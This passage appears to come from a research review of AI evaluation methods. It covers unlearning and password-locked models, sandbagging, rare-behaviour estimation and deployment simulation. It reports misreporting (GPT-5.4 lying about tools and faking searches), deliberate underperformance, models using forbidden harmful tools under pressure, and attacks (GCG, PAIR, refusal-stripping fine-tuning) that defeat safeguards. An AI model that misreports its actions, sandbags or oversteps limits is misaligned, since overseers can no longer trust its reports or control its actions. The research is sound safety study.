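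Five attacks changed only the text. Two, including GCG, used gradients to choose tokens. A third extended the prompt with tokens to which the model assigned high probability, a fourth was a version of PAIR, and the last was a handwritten introduction presenting the questions as part of a verified answer key. Each attack had to use the same added text for every question, so the text couldn't simply contain the answers.

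Che and colleagues call the other six tampering attacks:

- **Embedding attack.** It adjusts the vectors for the prompt's opening line, much like a soft prompt.
- **Latent attack.** It adjusts activations at the fifth layer.
- **Pruning.** It deletes the 15% of weights that seem least important.
- **Harmless fine-tuning.** It trains the model on Wikipedia text.
- **LoRA fine-tuning.** It trains a small set of added weights on biology papers.
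- **Full fine-tuning.** It trains all the weights on biology papers.

The first two leave the weights fixed, so the embedding attack would belong with the text attacks under the definition of input-space search that includes soft prompts.

The table shows the best version from each unlearning method. The first three numeric columns give the share of biology questions answered correctly, and the last gives a conversation quality score from 0 to 1.

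| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pullback and project | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
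| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting scored best on the paper's main measure, which rewards a method for lowering the biology score and penalises it for damaging general performance. After rerouting, the best text attack recovered about 5% of the lost accuracy, and the best tampering attack recovered about 91%. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that resisted tampering well, but it made the model's writing less fluent.

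Lack of computing time doesn't explain why the text attacks failed. GCG used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps. Che and colleagues report that unlearning can be reversed within 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, though they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

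These results don't show that other text would have recovered more than the text attacks did. A password-locked model has a known input that restores its ability, but nobody knows of one for an unlearned model. The 0.28 after rerouting might be close to the most that any text could recover. The 0.66 comes from a model with different weights, so it shows only what someone could do if the weights were public.

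### Can tampering predict unseen text attacks?

Che and colleagues suggest using tampering to estimate how well a model would withstand text attacks that nobody has tried yet. They recorded how much each of 11 attacks raised the score of each of 65 models. They then used principal component analysis to find a few profiles that, mixed in different proportions, come closest to reproducing every model's results. Three profiles explained 89% of the variation, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

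That figure is weaker evidence than it would be if the results were independent. The five text attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so they behaved almost like a single attack. All the models also came from the same original model, and 64 of them were snapshots from eight training runs.

The practical claim is that fine-tuning tends to overstate what a text attack could recover, which makes it a conservative estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a text attack known only to the co-authors who worked with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

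Fine-tuning gives a cautious but very loose estimate of how much a text attack can recover. After rerouting, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the best text attack raised it by 2. Assuming that a text attack could restore the original score of 0.70 would have given an almost equally good cautious estimate without any testing. Fine-tuning is more useful when the tester doesn't know what the model could do before the ability was suppressed, as with a sandbagging model.

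Milder forms of tampering gave better predictions of which models were vulnerable. The embedding and latent attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all tended to work best on the models where text attacks worked best. Che and colleagues also used groups of four attacks to predict the success of the strongest text attack. The fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when the four included tampering attacks. Including them didn't consistently improve predictions of how well text attacks did on average.

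The relationship was weaker on a different task. After allowing for what the original test already predicted, Che and colleagues found that only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with scores on the institute's own test of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on all eight models trained to refuse harmful requests, but it fell short on a ninth, which had been trained to comply with any request. Nine models were too few to establish a correlation. A commercial attack that spreads its request over several messages was stronger still, and fine-tuning didn't generally exceed it.

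The cautious estimate can fail completely on models with circuit-broken password locks. In Le and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, while the password, a short text, recovered nearly all of it. Tampering results are therefore not a mathematical upper bound, although Le and colleagues call them an upper bound.

Fine-tuning undid rerouting easily in Che and colleagues' experiment but poorly in Le and colleagues', with Niyigaba and colleagues' results in between. This is puzzling, but the models, data and training details all differed, and the strength of a lock evidently depends on more than the technique used.

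### Stripping out refusals

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well 21 models with public weights keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. For each model and each of nine attacks, they tried 40 settings and kept the one whose answers scored highest for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10% of its original value. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, including those of five models with special defences.

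The limit on lost knowledge was important. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful answers without it, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model with such a low score may have too little knowledge left to be much help with anything dangerous, even if its answers look compliant.

How strong a defence looked also depended on the search budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Under that attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 with the defence and 0.56 without it. Under a full-strength attack, none of the defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82.

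*TamperBench* measures whether a model stops refusing and how useful a judge rates its answers. It doesn't test whether tampering brings back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, so it can't replace experiments like those of Che and colleagues.

### Could fine-tuning teach the ability?

Measures such as excess description length can help determine whether fine-tuning revealed or taught an ability, but experiments with planted abilities allow more direct checks.

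For password-locked models, the strongest evidence that training reveals a hidden ability rather than teaching it is how little training they need. One worked solution can't teach a model to program. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which contain none of the hidden skill. This raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did, so training on almost anything can recover a little of the hidden ability.

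Grafting provides even better evidence because it makes the same change for every question, so it can't supply individual answers. Le and colleagues also fitted a direction to school science questions and used it on models that were withholding hazardous biology. This direction recovered about as much as one fitted to the biology questions. The models couldn't have learned those biology facts from the school questions, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

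The question is harder for unlearned models because nobody knows how much knowledge the unlearning left. Some of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning used papers on hazardous biology, which could have retaught the model what it had lost. But the single-step attack used only papers on harmless biology, and it's hard to see how one adjustment based on 64 harmless passages could teach a model the answers to questions about hazardous biology. Also, because the training material consisted of papers, it couldn't teach tricks for multiple-choice tests.

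Che and colleagues also ran the tampering attacks on the original model, and the best one raised its score only from 0.70 to 0.71. This shows that the attacks add little to a model that already has the knowledge, but not how much they would add to one that never had it. As with erased image generators, the best control would be a model trained from the start without the hazardous material, which the experiment didn't include.

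### Planted locks and real sandbagging

Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why a planted lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises on its own. A locked model can rely on a simple switch, while a model that sandbags for its own reasons might depend on its situation in more complicated ways. The locked model also tries to imitate weak answers and occasionally gives a good one, which reinforcement learning can build on, whereas it would have nothing to build on if a model never gave a good answer. Finally, the researchers had trained the strong model specifically on each task, so good answers may have been unusually easy to elicit.

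Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes, so a lock added at the end of training might be easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but all of them could be unlocked, and the amount of data was still small.

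The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase either. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model to do maths well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation, and its hidden ability was just as easy to unlock. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the hint's wording during training and tested with wording the models hadn't seen. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap for three families of models.

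These replies don't cover every case. When Le and colleagues trained a similar model that wrote out its answers instead of choosing a letter, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs. The decision to underperform seemed to be spread over many tokens in that model. Abilities are even harder to recover from circuit-broken models, and a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could use techniques like circuit breaking or train the model to break when someone fine-tunes it.

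Every model in these experiments underperformed because researchers had told or trained it to, so the recovery rates may not apply to a model that began sandbagging without such training. They may apply even less to a model that underperforms for a reason other than sandbagging, such as an unfamiliar format. Greenblatt and colleagues expect good answers to be harder to elicit in those cases, so fine-tuning might need far more examples.

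## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs across many inputs

OpenAI tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to the hate-related messages in this set 15.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it wrote hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 replies, about 400 times less often. The weights were the same, so most of the difference must come from the messages. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

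A propensity is an average over inputs:

rate = Σ P(x) × p(x)

As before, p(x) is the probability that input x leads to the behaviour. P(x) is how often x occurs in the reference distribution. Repeated sampling estimates p(x) for one input. A search looks for an input with a high p(x) and can ignore P(x), but estimating the behaviour's rate across inputs requires P(x) as well. Even the propensity bound holds only for the prompts that an investigator model writes.

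Researchers have used four main sources of inputs:

| Inputs | Where they come from | Rarest behaviour studied |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | A formula | 1 in a billion |
| A small set of test queries | Another language model | The worst of 90,000 queries |
| Random numbers turned into text | A formula and a second model's vocabulary | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Replayed conversations | Real users | About 1 in 200,000 |

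### Random tokens

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew inputs from reference distributions that a program can sample exactly. One consists of English words in random order, another of random hexadecimal characters, and another of Python code tokens that always end with a colon. The models always pick the highest-scoring token, so each input has one output. A token's rate is the share of inputs after which the model picks it.

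Wu and Hilton ran three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions to find the true rates at which the models output particular tokens. They then chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and tried to estimate those rates from only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, direct sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

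Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token, changing the distribution of inputs but not the model. One makes individual input tokens more likely when gradients indicate that they help produce the target. The other takes a random walk through the space of inputs, replacing one token at a time, much as GCG does. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because the effect of each input token in those models depends more on the other tokens.

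Another method, activation extrapolation, estimates how often the model picks a token without searching for inputs that produce it. It records the model's activations just before the final layer on ordinary inputs and splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 vectors give more than four billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model pick the token.

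Input search gave the more accurate estimates in Wu and Hilton's tests. But a search that finds no successes reports a rate of zero, whatever the true rate, and more careful weighting can't fix this because there are no weights to add up. In theory the estimate is still right on average over many runs, but that doesn't help someone who has done only one run.

Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Cryptographers designed this function so that nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Every search would therefore give an estimated rate of zero. But the rate is easy to estimate without searching. The 256-bit output behaves as if it were random, so each value should appear about once in 2^256 (roughly 10^77) inputs.

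Extrapolation assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent. It could also miss a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger if the trigger never appears in the sampled inputs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods again on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true rate p by

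loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The score is undefined when the estimate q is zero. Each method's estimates had therefore been adjusted before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true rates, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. A tester working on a real model doesn't know the true rates, so can't make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, input search often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation overestimated rates, especially for those tokens.

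They also introduced a method that moves through the space of activations in stages, getting closer to the target token at each stage. Whether it beat extrapolation depended on how the score penalised underestimates and overestimates. Under Wu and Hilton's formula, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. With penalties like these, extrapolation scored better because it tends to overestimate. With equal penalties, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

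Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the new method's estimates aren't guaranteed bounds. The method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and it may include activations that no text could produce. The lowest true rates are also uncertain. A rate of 1 in a billion is based on about four successes in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48% of the rate.

These experiments show that such low rates can be estimated for single tokens in tiny models. But the harmful behaviours that worry developers usually take many tokens, and users don't send words in random order.

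### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviours across the larger number of queries, assuming that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution.

They start by estimating p(x) for each test query, which they call its elicitation probability. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, some queries came closer to a harmful answer than others, and the highest probabilities contain information about what a larger sample would include. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that, for high scores,

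log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the probability whose score satisfies S(ψ) = 1/n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in a thousand has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when queries become ten times rarer. A straight-line extrapolation reduces it by another third for each further factor of ten. The highest elicitation probability is then forecast to be about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

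The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line. They argue by analogy: taking the best of more queries resembles optimising for longer, and the losses of language models tend to fall in a regular way as training continues. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. If the true distribution has a heavier tail, forecasts far enough ahead will be too low.

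To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that several Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

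The Gumbel method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

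In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, and the forecasts were better, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would have a probability above 50% of producing the term.

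Small chances add up over many queries, as they do over repeated draws from one prompt, so the worst query isn't always the main concern. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. The Gumbel method's estimates of this total risk were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten.

The method can account for a tail only if the test sample contains some sign of it. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that nearly always gets past a chatbot's refusals, while every other query has only a tiny chance of doing so. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Yet 100,000 later queries would have an 86% chance of including it. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour after release, as attackers probably would.

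### Nested events

If a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can reach its rare extreme in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this with RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's answers. They use it to measure how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power.

To create a prompt, RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns them into 40 vectors whose average and spread roughly match those of the token vectors in a second language model, the surrogate. RARETRAP then replaces each vector with the surrogate's nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The tokens need not form sentences, but the procedure defines a precise distribution that anyone can reproduce.

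Suppose F is the event that an answer reaches 6,000 tokens. Every such answer also passes lower thresholds on the way, so its probability is a product:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last intermediate event)

RARETRAP chooses each intermediate threshold so that about a tenth of the current answers pass it. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, it began with 1,000 random prompts, of which the top tenth led to answers of at least 492 tokens. The program made small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer was also at least 492 tokens long. It continued until it had a new set of 1,000. In that set, the top tenth reached 1,022 tokens, and in the next set the top tenth reached 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was

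0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 answers. With the same number of direct samples, a tester would expect to see fewer than one answer that long.

Like iterative unalignment, RARETRAP needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, so it doesn't help with all-or-nothing behaviours. Its accuracy for the rarest events is also uncertain. In four comparisons with direct sampling, its average estimates fell within the margin of error, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim that this validates its estimates of much lower rates.

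The choice of surrogate can greatly change the result. When Nemotron-Nano-9B served as its own surrogate, 54.5% of prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate was 0.93%. Both figures are valid, because the two surrogates produce different prompts and so define different propensities.

Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests how unusual the prompts were. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. The rate of very long answers ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

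### Replaying real conversations

Developers of popular chatbots have a much better source of inputs in the messages people sent to the previous model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use these in a method called Deployment Simulation. They pick random points in real conversations, keep everything up to the user's latest message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers make the same measurement on real traffic to test the forecast.

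The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic but not all of it.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The team finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before any team member had looked at the outcomes.

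| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts it had reason to doubt | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts across the models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behaviour was 21 times more common than forecast. It was also three times as common as in GPT-5.2, although it had been forecast to become less common.

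Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Counting changes of any size, they were right in 20 and 16 of 27 cases, respectively. Challenging Prompts cover only disallowed content. Across all the tracked behaviours with large changes, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

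An even simpler forecast is that a behaviour's rate will not change. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but no more accurate on average. Williams and colleagues point out that their method was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours their method, because those are by definition the cases where a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows in advance which cases they will be.

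The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Web searches and other tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on the state of the outside world. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair wrongly chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original run, the code and records of similar tool calls, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

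Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and that recognition can distort a measured rate. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of runs from conventional evaluations.

The method can't measure very rare behaviours. For a new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues put the lowest detectable rate at about 2.86 in 100,000 replies. They examined about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in use and assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of that size, a behaviour at the lowest detectable rate would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit, since they could check it on only one new misbehaviour, calculator hacking.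 For behaviours that the team already tracks, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a detection limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A developer could apply Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to replayed conversations to estimate the rates of rarer failures, though this would require many answers to each message. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards. Neither approach would help with behaviours that appear only when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because users wouldn't have asked for it in the old conversations.

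Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's data, so the team also made forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the WildChat conversations were with much older models, and it suggests that the mix of everyday requests changes slowly enough for public data to be useful.

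### Constructed scenarios

Some behaviours are almost never possible in ordinary chats. Few users give a chatbot the tools to disable a security system, for example, so researchers who replay ordinary chats learn little about whether it would disable one. They can instead write scenarios in which the behaviour is possible.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as a tight deadline or a shortage of money, to make 5,874 tests. The scenarios involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. In each one, the model has a task and two simulated tools that can complete it. One tool is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. Both tools are easy to use, so the choice shouldn't depend on skill.

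The safe tool always fails. The model is told that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in anything the model did. It then receives up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish the job. The test ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. The model's score is the share of tests in which it used the harmful tool.

In 79.0% of tests under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a tool despite warnings about its consequences. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8% of tests when the tool had an alarming name, such as one that mentioned forcing a privilege escalation. When the same tools had harmless-sounding names but unchanged descriptions and warnings, the rate rose to 59.3%. o4-mini seems to have relied much more on the name than on the stated consequences.

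Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability hardly predicts its propensity to use the harmful tools. A developer therefore can't infer how a model will behave in these situations from its maths or programming scores, and has to measure both capability and propensity.

The reference distribution here consists of emergencies in which every safe attempt fails, so 79.0% does not estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would do harm in a real job. The scoring also gives a model many chances to fail. A model with a 5% chance of giving in after each of twelve messages would give in during 46% of tests. The benchmark resembles a search in this respect, because it raises the pressure until the model gives in or the test ends. To convert the score into a rate in real use, a tester would need to know how often agents face such pressure and how often they have access to a harmful tool.

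### When more of a trait isn't better

The best rate of use for a harmful tool is zero, but many other tendencies can be too weak as well as too strong. A chatbot that answers questions beyond its knowledge will invent facts, while one that is too cautious will refuse questions it could have answered correctly. The refusal rate alone can't show which problem a model has.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues handle this with what they call an ideal band. They start from a standard model of ability in educational testing, which gives the probability of success on a task as

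P = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the difference. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. More ability therefore never hurts. For a propensity, they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two such curves:

P = A × σ(a × (θ − b₁)) × σ(a × (b₂ − θ))

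The probability is high when θ lies between the limits and drops as θ moves outside them. The parameter A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and a increases when the band is narrow so that P stays near one half at the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and the ordinary ability model remains.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option earns the most on average. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. In this example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With a equal to 1 before the adjustment, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

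How strong a preference must be to change a model's choice depends on how much the model would lose by following it. Suppose a model prefers red and must choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If it contains $200, only a strong preference does. Both tasks measure the same trait, but a test with only the second kind would miss mild preferences.

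A tester can convert a model's position on such a scale into a success rate for any mix of tasks whose bands are known. If half the tasks given to the model at 1 have a band from −3 to 1 and half have a band from −1 to 3, it succeeds on 54% of the first kind and 100% of the second, or 77% overall. If nine-tenths are of the first kind, its overall success rate falls to 58%. The tester doesn't have to run the model again when the reference distribution changes.

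Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models, which they prompted to lean one way or the other on four traits, including caution about risk and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used GPT-4.1 to estimate the band for each task from written guidelines. Positions estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensity with capability gave better predictions than either alone.

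The conversion works only if a model keeps roughly the same position from one task to the next. In *PropensityBench*, o4-mini's score almost quadrupled when only the names of the tools changed, which suggests that this condition can fail. Written guidelines for rating each task by its consequences would put both versions in the same band, so the predicted behaviour would be the same for both.

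## Where search overstates or understates real-world risk

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write working malware, but the developer's logs show that no customer has received any. To estimate how much harm the chatbot will do, the tester also needs to know who else could find the prompt, what could stop the malware from reaching a victim, and whether the model might do something similar without being asked.

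### Bounding people and bounding models

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on some measure of a model's risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) the model inserts into its developer's code each month. The developer builds a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the model to perform it as well as possible, and extrapolates from the result.

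A search alone gives a lower bound. In the essay, the developer gets an upper bound by replacing the untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous and measuring what the stand-in can do.

In human-bounding elicitation, the developer pays a red team to stand in for malicious users and attack the model as they would. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the worry that inputs in real use will trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't. The developer prompts or trains a version of the model to behave as dangerously as it can, and uses that version as a stand-in for the model in real use.

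Human-bounding elicitation works only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and outperform all the lone terrorists who might attack a model. The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. If a red team has a 60% chance of finding a working prompt, and each of 500 attackers has an independent 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

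The test results also apply only while the deployment stays the same. Attackers' methods improve, but a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond. It can't do so once it has published the weights, and according to the essay, it is doubtful that any developer could build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

Generalization-bounding elicitation needs more premises. A developer may prompt a helpful-only model, which is a version trained to comply with every request. The argument then has three premises, each open to an objection:

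1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or imitating a person who would do the task badly. But the list may be incomplete.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these. That is plausible for reluctance, which would show up on many of the dangerous tasks used in training. But a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks might never do so in training.
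3. The remaining ones are unlikely. The developer can check whether the model is able to devise a sandbagging strategy, or whether its scores fall below the trend set by earlier models. But it's hard to spot a suspiciously low score on a skill whose normal level nobody knows, such as fooling a monitor.

The developer can instead fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one. This argument needs different premises:

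1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks will also underperform on the training tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags only on the one about colluding with other models. There is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, where training can't correct it directly. Making the two sets more alike helps, but then training may teach the ability instead of revealing it.
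2. Training penalises underperformance. This requires people who can demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it, or at least recognise a poor attempt. A model's best strategy may also be unlike a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.
3. The penalty removes the underperformance. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying a good strategy, which leaves nothing to reward. A person could tell it to try that strategy, but only after thinking of it.

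The last premise held up well on ordinary password locks but failed on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models.

The essay also relied on a judgement that models could barely reason about sandbagging, which no longer offers general reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

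### What rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access it has). They must use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, for instance through sandbagging.

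The code also sets two standards for elicitation effort. Elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could achieve, which is human-bounding elicitation, and it must match the expected context of use, including the tools the model will have. The second standard is closer to choosing a reference distribution, although the code doesn't prescribe how to turn either result into a rate of harm.

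Company frameworks mostly set capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

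These thresholds can change what a developer does before any user has access to the model. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026 after internal tests showed that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took steps to prevent it. Most concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others concern automated AI research and models that might undermine human control.

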